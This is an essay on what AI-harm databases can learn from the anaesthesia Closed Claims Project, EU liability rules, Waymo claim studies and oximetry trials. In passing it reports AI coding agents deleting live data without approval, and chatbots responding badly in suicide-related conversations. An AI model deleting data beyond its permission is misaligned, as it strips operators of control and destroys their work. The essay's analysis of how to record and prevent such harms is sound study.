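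In Europe, a third party's conduct does not reduce a company's liability for a defective product. If hackers exploit a security flaw, for instance, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The victim's own fault can reduce or remove the company's liability, so arguments about user misuse will remain important.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update that was within their control. However, a better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective. Even if an ASA-style reviewer judges that a safeguard invented in 2028 would have prevented a harm in 2027, a court could still find that the product was safe enough when the harm occurred.

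#### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the logs. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. In certain situations, the court also presumes part of what the claimant has to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
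| --- | --- |
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

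The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reasoned similarly on a smaller point, accepting Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight because Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

Presumptions are a sensible way to resolve a dispute when one side controls the evidence, but they can make a database misleading. A company that lost its logs could be found liable even if its product worked properly. If coders entered "defective product" for every such judgement, the database would record some failures of record-keeping as failures of engineering. The form should distinguish a defect that a court found from one that it presumed.

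National differences add to the problem. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption in the table easier to obtain there. Courts in Finland and Italy might then reach different verdicts on identical harms.

The disclosure rules could also weaken the case for McGregor's advice that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. According to Reed Smith, many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so a European claimant may be able to obtain them.

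#### Harms that the Directive leaves out

Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. This would cover the type of harm in the Character.AI case, but not SaaStr's lost business records or the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the victims were companies. Moffatt lost only money, so that claim would also have needed a different law.

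The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

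That would matter for events like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who is responsible when AI agents cause harm before commercial release. There may be no deployer or user at that stage, which should make it simpler to attribute the harm to the developer, but a law about products on the market is poorly suited to such cases.

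The Directive requires the Commission to set up a free public collection of final judgments from national appeal courts and the highest courts, which will eventually help people who build databases of AI harms. The judgments will explain how judges assigned responsibility, which settlements do not. But the collection will cover only disputes litigated to a final judgment, and the first judgments are probably years away.

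### The Air Canada case coded twice

A reviewer can code a case by who was at fault or by who could have put a safeguard in place. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* includes enough detail to code it both ways.

| Party | Was it at fault? | Could it have put a safeguard in place? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada, the deployer | Yes; it did not take reasonable care | Yes; it could have compared the chatbot's answers with its policy page |
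| The chatbot's developer | Not considered | Unknown; it might have restricted answers to the airline's current policy |
| Air Canada's telephone agent | Not considered | Perhaps; the agent could have explained the rule when quoting the fare |
| Jake Moffatt, the user | No; relying on the chatbot was reasonable | Only by opening the link and noticing the contradiction |

A reviewer coding by fault can record "deployer" and stop there. Coding by safeguard takes more work, because the right safeguard depends on how the chatbot produced its answer. If somebody had written the answer in advance, comparing it with the policy page would have revealed the error. If a language model generated it, the airline could have tested hundreds of questions without seeing that answer, and restricting what the model could draw on might have been more useful. In either case, the safeguard would probably have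 prevented the harm, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Coding by fault can easily overlook the telephone agent. Moffatt spoke to the agent on the day of the first booking, and nothing in the evidence shows that the agent mentioned the rule about applying after travel. Mentioning it might have prevented the loss, regardless of the chatbot's faults. The record should also include the link to the policy page as a safeguard that was present and failed.

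Coding cases by safeguard is more useful for prevention than coding them by who was at fault. A hundred cases coded by safeguard could show how many of the errors a routine check would have caught and who could have run it, whereas coding them "deployer at fault" would mostly show that customers sue the company they dealt with. Coding by safeguard also reveals missing facts, such as the type of chatbot, that a future investigator should ask for.

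There is a case for keeping fault in the database, because the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to install safeguards, and people who study those incentives need to know who paid. But coders should take this entry from the court's decision or the settlement, and leave it blank if there was neither. Their own opinions about fault would add little, because the ASA's reviewers often disagreed about care in a much simpler setting.

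Coders could also use the safeguard entry to assign blame. A developer can nearly always add another filter, so a careless coder might list the developer in every case. To prevent this, the coder should name a safeguard from the project's dated list and cite evidence that the listed party controlled the relevant setting or decision.

McGregor wants reporting to be blameless, as in aviation, where people report failures because they know the purpose is to stop them happening again. Leaving out verdicts on fault would bring a database closer to that, but an entry stating that a routine check would have prevented an injury could still help a claimant. A project that records which safeguards would have prevented harm therefore needs to protect its sources at least as carefully as the ASA did.

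## What can be concluded from a collection of claims

Claims show how anaesthesia has injured people, but not how often. Cheney wrote that the insurers in the Closed Claims Project covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anaesthetists practising in the United States. Nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured anaesthetists had given, so the project could not calculate the risk of any injury. The 94 respiratory claims that involved a tube in the oesophagus would be much more alarming if they came from a million anaesthetics than if they came from 100 million.

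The claims are not a random sample of injuries either. Many injured patients never file a claim, and some people file one without any apparent injury. Posner points out that the database also over-represents severe harm, because many minor claims end before the insurer has investigated them thoroughly.

Cheney concluded that claims can be used to generate hypotheses about how injuries happen and how to prevent them, but not to test them. For example, spinal cord damage was the most common nerve injury in claims from the 1990s. Cheney linked this partly to spinal and epidural injections in patients taking drugs that stop blood clotting, and suggested a study of patients given such a drug during blood vessel surgery, comparing those who had the injection with those who did not. Claims could not be used to test this link because they leave out patients who had the injection and were not harmed.

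By the same rule, the finding that monitors would have prevented 31.5% of the injuries was a hypothesis. Researchers could test it only by comparing patients with and without the monitors, as they later did in trials of pulse oximetry.

### How poorly claims match negligent injuries

To find out which injuries lead to claims, researchers have to identify injuries independently of the claims. Edbril and Lagasse (1999), in *Relationship between Malpractice Litigation and Human Errors*, did this at a university hospital in New York that gave 37,924 anaesthetics from 1992 to 1994. Staff and chart reviewers reported every bad outcome they found to the anaesthesia department, which decided at monthly meetings whether an anaesthetist or nurse had made an error in each case. Separately, the hospital's risk managers tracked legal action until the end of 1997.

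The department reviewed 734 bad outcomes, of which 229 were disabling, and attributed 13 of the disabling injuries to human error. Lawyers took action over 18 injuries, although in 13 cases they only sent a letter warning of a possible lawsuit. None of the 18 was among the disabling injuries attributed to error. The only claim that had closed was for a nerve injury, and the patient received $60,000 although the department considered the care sound.

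One of the 13 patients died after a breathing tube was placed in the oesophagus and nobody noticed. A capnometer is better at revealing this accident than any other, yet the death had led to no legal action at least three years later, so it might never have entered a database of claims. Six of the other patients could not breathe adequately after the operation and needed the tube put back. Ten of the 18 legal actions concerned injuries to peripheral nerves or soft tissue. Someone who read only this hospital's legal files would have learned little about failed breathing.

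Edbril and Lagasse considered two explanations for the mismatch. The department might have been unable to recognise substandard care, or the courts might have been bad at identifying the patients who deserved compensation. They thought the second was more likely, because a stable group of specialists had reviewed the cases together using set definitions. But those specialists were judging their own colleagues, and they found human error in only 12% of the bad outcomes.

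The numbers are also too small to show that negligence makes no difference. All 18 legal actions concerned disabling injuries. A random sample of 18 from the 229 disabling injuries would include, on average, about one of the 13 that involved error, and would include none of them about a third of the time. If error had made a patient three times as likely to take legal action, there would have been only about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 13 led to legal action. The study is therefore evidence against a strong link between error and legal action, but not against a weak one.

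The Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose figures Anderson gives in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, found a similar mismatch across medicine as a whole. The Harvard researchers sampled 31,429 hospital records from New York in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened them for signs of injury, and pairs of doctors reviewed the suspicious ones. The analysis covered 280 injuries that the doctors attributed to negligence. The researchers then looked for malpractice claims from the same patients and found 47.

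| What the reviewers found | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| An injury caused by negligence | 8 |
| An injury without negligence | 13 |
| No injury from medical care | 26 |
| Total | 47 |

So 272 of the 280 negligent injuries (97%) had not led to a claim, and only 17% of the claims matched a negligent injury.

Anderson, who chaired a malpractice insurer, objected that the researchers had defined negligence too loosely. A second team of doctors re-read 318 of the records and found about the same number of injuries, but not in the same patients. More than half of all the injuries in the study, negligent or not, healed within a month, and few families would sue over those. These criticisms are fair, but the mismatch would remain even if half of the 280 had been wrongly labelled. If all eight claims came from the other 140 patients, 132 of them (94%) would still not have claimed.

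A claim can be useful in a review of safeguards even if no one was negligent. The bigger problem is that injuries that lead to claims may be more or less preventable than other injuries. In the invented figures below, reviewers make no mistakes, but severe injuries are both more preventable and more likely to lead to a claim.

| | Severe injuries | Minor injuries | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
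| Number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Preventable with a monitor | 50 | 90 | 140 (14%) |
| Led to a claim | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Led to a claim and were preventable | 15 | 3 | 18 (30%) |

A review of the claims would put the preventable share at 30%, when the true share among all injuries is 14%. The error can also go the other way, as it did at the New York hospital, where the legal actions missed the breathing failures that a monitor might have caught. A project therefore can't correct for the bias just by lowering its percentages.

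### A registry with a denominator

When the Closed Claims Project's investigators examined claims for injured children, they could not tell why the heart had stopped in many of the claims for cardiac arrest. So in 1994 they and a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics helped to set up the Pediatric Perioperative Cardiac Arrest Registry to study these arrests directly.

Hospitals sent the registry their cases whether or not anyone had sued, and the registry also recorded how many anaesthetics the hospitals had given. Cheney could therefore report a rate of 2.7 arrests per 10,000 anaesthetics for 1994 to 1997. With nearly 300 cases, chance alone would make this rate vary only between about 2.4 and 3.0. A later rate of 2.0 would suggest a real improvement, as long as the hospitals were still reporting as thoroughly and treating similar children.

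The registry also had weaknesses. The hospitals may not have been typical, and any arrest they failed to report would have made anaesthesia look safer than it was. But the investigators could use the registry to answer questions they could not answer from claims, and they knew what to ask because they had read the claims first.

A project on AI harms could follow the same order. Suppose its claims included several in which a coding agent had deleted live data, as Replit's did, and reviewers could not tell why. The project could ask 60 companies that use such agents to report every unauthorised deletion over a year, including those they recovered from, and the number of tasks the agents carried out. The companies would probably want the project to publish only pooled figures.

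### AI harms that rarely lead to claims

To bring a claim, a person has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, and have lost enough to make a dispute worthwhile. Deaths, wrongful arrests and large business losses can meet these conditions. If a faulty billing system overcharges a million customers by $4 each, the total loss is $4 million, but hardly any of them will bring a claim. In some countries the customers can sue as a group, but then the database will contain one claim for a million people.

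Discrimination may be invisible to the people it harms. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. Each rejected woman receives the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and nothing in her file shows that she would have done better as a man. An anaesthetist can recognise a brain injury in a single patient. To discover this kind of harm, however, an investigator has to compare rejection rates, which requires a denominator, the number of qualified applicants in each group.

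News-based databases miss many of the same cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for incident reports to capture, and that researchers need surveys and companies' own data instead. They also describe how a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

The number of harms recorded for an AI system can double because people use the system twice as much, because it has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists report twice as large a share of its harms.

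Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these for chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase in harm. To estimate the number of conversations, they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots each month and OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly.

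| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. A regulator would have needed both the incident count and the share of bad responses to see both changes.

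The estimates are shaky. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. OpenAI had measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations, so the shares of bad responses are probably too high for ordinary conversations. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. A rough denominator is still much better than none, provided that its uncertainty appears beside the result.

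### The delay before a claim reaches the database

An anaesthesia injury took an average of five years to reach the database. Posner reports that claims took from six months to more than 10 years to close. The delay slowed the project even though the field changed gradually. The American Society of Anesthesiologists published its guidelines for difficult airways in 1993, and Cheney wrote six years later that it would take several more years to collect enough claims to judge the guidelines' effect.

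AI models change much faster. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, about 20% during August and September, and about 8% from October. If a claim over a conversation in July 2025 took the usual five years to reach a database, it would arrive in mid-2030. Reviewers would then be studying a model that OpenAI had replaced as the default within weeks of the harm.

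Old claims would still have some value, because some failures depend less on the model than on how a company deploys it. If a company let an agent delete live data without anyone's approval, the lesson would still apply to a company that gave a newer agent the same access in 2030. But a finding that a particular model missed signs of distress would probably be out of date by then. Reviewers should therefore separate these two kinds of finding and give the date of the harm with each.

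The delay also distorts comparisons between years. In 2001, most of the database's claims from the 1990s concerned events before 1995, because many later claims had not yet closed. The number of closed claims by year of injury will fall towards the present even if nothing has become safer. Claims that close quickly may also differ from the rest, since disputes over large sums are likely to take longer.

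A project can reduce the delay by recording claims when people file them and adding the details later. It would lose some of the valuable parts of a closed file, such as the testimony and the final payment, but researchers could notice a new kind of harm years sooner.

### Waymo's claims per mile

Most of these problems don't apply to driverless taxis, because their operators know how far the cars have driven and insurers know how often human drivers cause claims. One operator, Waymo, has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its cars' claim rate with that of human drivers.

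*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same postal areas. Liability claims come from people who say the insured driver caused their loss, so they are a rough measure of crashes for which that driver was to blame. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found substantially fewer claims against Waymo.

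In December 2024, Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* reported a larger comparison, covering 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human benchmark came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

| Type of claim | Against Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
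| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The last column is a harder test for Waymo, because it compares Waymo with people driving 2018 to 2021 models that had modern aids such as automatic emergency braking.

#### Interests and objections

Three of the 2023 paper's six authors worked for Waymo and the other three for Swiss Re. Waymo benefits from evidence that its cars are safe. When Waymo (2022) announced the partnership, Swiss Re said it wanted to make autonomous vehicles insurable, which would give it a new market. But a reinsurer that underestimates claims loses money, so Swiss Re also had a reason to estimate them accurately.

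The study rests on few claims, especially for injuries. By a rough calculation, Waymo could have had only two injury claims by luck even if its true average for that distance were seven. Seven would still be almost three-quarters below the human figure, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results. People can also file claims months after a crash, so a count made soon after the driving will be too low unless the researchers allow for late claims.

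A harder objection to answer is that people may not be equally likely to claim against Waymo and against a human driver. A driver with a weak case might not claim if the Waymo car recorded the crash from every side, which would reduce claims against Waymo without making its cars safer. But some people may be more willing to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour. The study's figures cannot show which effect is stronger.

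#### A check from crash reports

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crash reports, which don't depend on who decides to claim. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't tell the police about real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 reports from all operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case.

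They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo had a lower rate than human drivers in three of the four cities, but in Austin, where it had driven little, its rate was 3% higher.

The 68% reduction is smaller than those in the claims study, but the two results are compatible. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash, and thought that the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. A liability claim depends on blame, so a car that other people run into will look better on claims than on crashes. The injury figures need more careful interpretation, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one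 person in it.

The check was not completely independent, since the mileage came from Waymo. It also didn't cover Waymo's competitors. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that, according to the trade association NAMIC, insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can price automated driving differently.

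Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so the 2024 claims study covered only about 15% of that distance. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) gives a newer figure from Waymo's own research, a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or worse injuries over more than 220 million miles. However, that figure is based on crashes, so it can't replace an updated count of claims.

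#### What remains without the mileage

When operators of driverless cars keep their mileage private, researchers can't calculate a crash rate, but they can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) makes this comparison. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was also much smaller.

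A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't show that driverless cars have fewer of them per mile. If other drivers ran into driverless cars from behind very often, the share of every other crash type would shrink. An AI database without denominators has the same problem, and it also needs a comparison group coded in the same way. Jang could use a national sample of human crashes, but nobody has a similar sample of mistakes by human customer-service staff.

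Jang also found that the companies' descriptions affected the coding. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given only the operators' narratives classified just seven the same way, although it was instructed to judge by the contact alone. An AI database that relies on deployers' accounts could easily contain the same kind of error about who or what caused a harm.

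#### Why driving is unusually suited to this method

Driving has a natural unit of use, the mile, which cars record automatically. Insurers have covered ordinary drivers for decades, so a human benchmark already exists. A person whose car has been hit knows at once that it happened and which vehicle hit it. Because a robotaxi company runs its own fleet, researchers can match claims to miles without combining records from hundreds of deployers.

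Few other AI products have all of these advantages. A chatbot company can count conversations, but one may be a request for a recipe and another may last for months. There are also no insurance claims over bad advice from human friends with which to compare a chatbot's harms.

Software that reads medical scans is closer to anaesthesia, since hospitals can count the scans and insurers already handle claims over tumours that radiologists missed. But a patient may not discover a missed tumour for years, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software. Researchers would learn sooner how often the software misses tumours by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans.

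## Requiring a safeguard and finding out whether it works

If claims can only suggest hypotheses, the reviewers' verdict on the oximeter and the capnometer should have led to a trial before anyone made the monitors compulsory. But in the United States, many anaesthetists had bought the monitors by 1989, national rules followed in 1990 and 1991, and the one large trial did not appear until 1993.

### How the monitors became compulsory

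The first detailed rules came from Harvard, where anaesthetists were 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. John Eichhorn, a Harvard anaesthetist, chaired the committee that wrote the rules. The committee based them partly on 13 years of losses at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, according to Holzer (1989), writing for Harvard's insurer in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*. The committee expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), the paper that announced the rules to the profession.

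Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, reproduces the Harvard rules. The anaesthetist had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, display the electrocardiogram continuously, and use an oxygen analyser and an alarm for a disconnected ventilator. The anaesthetist also had to monitor breathing continuously, but could choose how. Watching the breathing bag or listening to the chest was enough, so an anaesthetist could follow every rule without an oximeter or a capnometer.

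The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted national monitoring standards in October 1986. According to *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987), its committee had read case files from Harvard's insurer, Washington State and the Closed Claims Project, and concluded that better monitoring during surgery would do more good than any other change. The claims data helped the committee choose what to work on but did not settle which devices to require. The committee thought it impractical to demand costly equipment that might be in short supply, and it had questions about how consistently oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors performed. The text the ASA published only "encouraged" the use of both.

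Much of the 1986 document was about anaesthetists' behaviour. Its first standard required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout, because some anaesthetists still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment. Calling the rules "standards" also gave them legal force. Eichhorn explains that an anaesthetist who deliberately ignored a published standard and injured a patient could expect to lose the lawsuit.

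| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| March 1985 | Harvard adopts its standards, which it revises in July |
| October 1986 | The ASA adopts national standards that encourage both monitors |
| 1987 | A Massachusetts insurer offers discounts to anaesthetists who use them |
| January 1990 | The ASA requires a quantitative measure of blood oxygen |
| January 1991 | The ASA requires a carbon dioxide check after a breathing tube goes in |

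The 1990 rule required "a quantitative method of assessing oxygenation such as pulse oximetry" (Eichhorn, 1990, *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed*). It specified a function and gave the device as an example, which left room for better methods. The 1991 rule did not require a capnometer throughout every operation, but according to *ASA Standards Amended* in the APSF Newsletter, it addressed the cause of catastrophe that earlier safety efforts had apparently affected least.

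The monitors were already widespread when the ASA required oximetry in 1990. Among claims for death or brain damage, the share in which they were in use rose from 6% for 1985 to 70% for 1989, so the requirement mostly formalised what members were already doing. The reviewers' finding that monitors would have prevented 31.5% of injuries appeared only in 1989, so it cannot have influenced the 1986 standards, although earlier batches of claims did.

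Gravenstein had predicted something like this in March 1986. He wrote that nobody would find scientific evidence that any particular set of rules helped the average patient, but that critics would ask whether following the rules could possibly hurt. He added that anyone who admitted the rules might help had taken the first step towards adopting them.

### The case that the monitors prevented harm

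#### Accidents at Harvard

In 1989 Eichhorn published a review of serious accidents among 1,001,000 healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. According to Islam and Auerbach's *Chapter 24. The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, part of an evidence review for the US government, he found 11 accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Eight involved a failure to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, and Eichhorn judged them preventable. Ten of the 11 happened before the standards took effect in mid-1985 and one afterwards.

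There were about 682,000 anaesthetics before the standards and 319,000 after them, so the accident rate fell from about one in 68,000 to one in 319,000. That is a large improvement, but it is based on only 11 accidents. If the standards had made no difference and the accidents had occurred at random over the whole period, there would still have been about a 9% chance of seeing one or none after the standards. Duncan and Cohen cite an estimate that the difference was unlikely to become statistically significant before 2030.

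The result depends on which period one late accident is assigned to. In *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, Pierce (1989) counted no major catastrophes in about 280,000 Harvard anaesthetics since August 1985. If the late accident belonged in the earlier period, chance would produce such a result only about 1.5% of the time.

Even a real improvement would not show that the oximeter or the capnometer caused it, because the Harvard rules required alarms, oxygen analysers and constant attention, but neither of those monitors. Eichhorn was also evaluating rules he had helped to write. Duncan and Cohen add that new drugs, new techniques and written standards arrived at nearly the same time as the monitors, while the training of American anaesthetists was getting longer.

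A second hospital series has the same weakness. Between 1969 and 1985, Keenan and Boyan's hospital had 11 cardiac arrests from lack of oxygen in 163,240 anaesthetics. After it adopted routine oximetry, it had none in 31,000. At the earlier rate, about two arrests would be expected in 31,000 anaesthetics, and there would be none by chance roughly one time in eight.

#### Claims for lack of oxygen

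Claims files seemed to confirm the improvement. Problems with breathing caused at least half of the claims for death and brain damage from 1980 to 1986, but by 1992 they were no more common than problems with the heart and circulation, according to OpenAnesthesia's online teaching article *ASA Closed Claims*.

In 1987 the Joint Underwriting Association (JUA) of Massachusetts, a state-controlled malpractice insurer, began giving discounts to anaesthetists who agreed to follow the ASA standards and to use both monitors where appropriate. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that the insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. From January 1988 to March 1989 it received none, and over the next 11 months it received two, one of which it traced to faulty equipment.

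Pierce gives a much higher starting figure of 27 major claims of this kind in the 18 months to the end of 1986. The two counts must be based on different definitions or periods, but both fall to zero in 1988.

The fall may have come too quickly for the monitors to explain all of it. People often file a claim a year or more after the injury, so part of the drop in 1988 would have been in claims about operations before the discount scheme began. The insurer also noted that none of the anaesthetists named in six claims from late 1987 had joined the scheme. That comparison is weak because of the same delay in filing, and because the first anaesthetists to join were probably those who already owned the monitors and took safety seriously.

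#### Insurance premiums

Eichhorn considers falling premiums the best evidence. Harvard's anaesthetists paid 66% less in 1991 than in 1986, and he argues that insurers cut prices only for financial reasons. Pierce's figures are more informative. In a national study in the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of malpractice claims but about 11% of the cost, so the average anaesthesia claim cost roughly three times the average for all doctors. At the insurer St. Paul in 1989, anaesthesia still accounted for 3.5% of the claims but only 3.6% of the cost. Anaesthetists apparently still faced claims as often as before, but over less serious injuries.

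But premiums are a poor measure of the monitors' effect. Part of Harvard's 33% cut in 1989 was a reduction given to every specialty, and Claims Journal (2008) reports that nearly all Massachusetts doctors paid less in 2005 than in 1990, after inflation. Insurers may also cut premiums because they expect claims to fall. Moss's *Insurance Premiums Cut in New Jersey* describes an insurer that expected claims to fall further because anaesthetists were following the state's new standards. If insurers believed that the monitors worked, their premiums would partly reflect that belief.

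Pierce thought that standards and monitors deserved much of the credit, but admitted that the causes were "hotly debated" and might never be known precisely.

### The case that they made little difference

#### The trend in severe claims

In 2006 Cheney and colleagues looked for the effect of the monitors in the Closed Claims Project's database, which by then held 6,894 claims. The share of claims for death or permanent brain damage had fallen from 56% in 1975 to 27% in 2000. The decline had begun years before the monitors came into use, and it did not visibly speed up at that point.

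A real effect should have been visible in the claims. Suppose that 50 of every 100 claims were for death or brain damage, and that the two monitors could have prevented 25 of those and four of the others, to match the 29% from the 1989 study. When use rose by 64 percentage points, about 16 severe claims and two or three others should have disappeared, leaving 34 severe claims out of about 81, or 42%. A drop of eight points in four years, on top of the existing trend, ought to show in a database with some 265 claims a year. These proportions are invented, but they suggest that the monitors prevented less than the reviewers expected, or that something hid the effect.

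In *To See or Not to See*, an editorial published with the study, Robert Lagasse (2006) argued that claims should never be used to show whether a monitor works. He thought many things could have hidden an effect of the monitors. As many as 35 insurers had contributed to the database over the years, but only 18 were still active, and a change of insurers could change the mix of claims. A trend towards legal caps on payments for pain and suffering had also made lawyers keener on younger clients with lost wages than on deaths among older patients. Lagasse asked whether the investigators would have credited the monitors if the decline had happened to start in 1985. The question is fair, and it implies that the timing of the decline cannot prove either that the monitors worked or that they failed.

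The monitors were in use in 66% of the later respiratory claims, which sounds damning. What it means depends on how many patients had monitors, which nobody recorded. If 66% of all patients had them, monitored patients were just as likely as others to end up in a respiratory claim. If 90% had them, monitored patients were only about a fifth as likely:

(66 ÷ 90) / (34 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.22

Many patients suffered breathing injuries with a monitor attached. OpenAnesthesia describes a later study of claims for death and brain damage from 2002 to 2013, when oximetry had been compulsory for over a decade. Its investigators concluded that anaesthetists had probably failed to notice, understand or anticipate a danger in more than three-quarters of the cases. Failing to notice was the most common of these errors, and 60% of the things they missed were breathing problems.

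#### The Danish trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties, because chance decides which patients have the monitor. Researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room.

| Result | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosed lack of oxygen in the blood | 19 times as common | – |
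| Patients with signs of a starved heart muscle during surgery | 12 | 26 |
| Patients with one or more complications afterwards | 10% | 9.4% |
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 5 days |

The first row mostly shows that staff without an oximeter did not notice when oxygen fell. Staff who did notice gave more oxygen in the recovery room and more often gave naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. Yet complications were no less common, and equal numbers of patients died in hospital.

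The difference in heart trouble could be a real benefit, but it is one favourable result among many comparisons. The trial gives much stronger evidence about complications as a whole. By a rough calculation, oximetry is unlikely to have prevented them in more than about two patients per 1,000.

The anaesthetists had a better impression of the device. In a questionnaire, 18% said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure using one. Those 18% may have been right, but an anaesthetist who corrects a fall in oxygen never finds out what would have happened otherwise. A reviewer of closed claims has to make a similar guess about whether a monitor would have prevented an injury that did happen.

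#### The Cochrane review

*Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery*, a 2014 Cochrane review, found five published trials with 22,992 patients in total. Oximetry detected lack of oxygen, and patients monitored with it had 1.5 to three times fewer such episodes in recovery. The review found no evidence that oximetry affected complications, mental function after surgery or deaths.

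The review adds less to the Danish result than it seems to, because the Danish patients make up 90% of its total. Citing both as separate evidence largely counts the same patients twice. The five trials were also too different for the reviewers to combine.

### How the monitors could have worked and the trial missed it

The disasters in the claims files were extremely rare. At Harvard's rate before the standards, the roughly 10,400 Danish patients without an oximeter would have had about 0.15 major accidents, so most likely there were none for an oximeter to prevent. The Danish patients included sicker people than Eichhorn's, but even at the rate in Keenan and Boyan's hospital, they would have had fewer than one oxygen-related arrest. A trial would need roughly a million patients in each group to confirm an improvement as large as Harvard's.

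The trial and the claims reviews covered different harms. The trial counted everyday complications such as infections, most of which an oximeter could hardly affect. The reviewers read about patients who had gone without oxygen for minutes while nobody realised. An oximeter can be very good at preventing that kind of harm even if it barely reduces the complications the trial counted.

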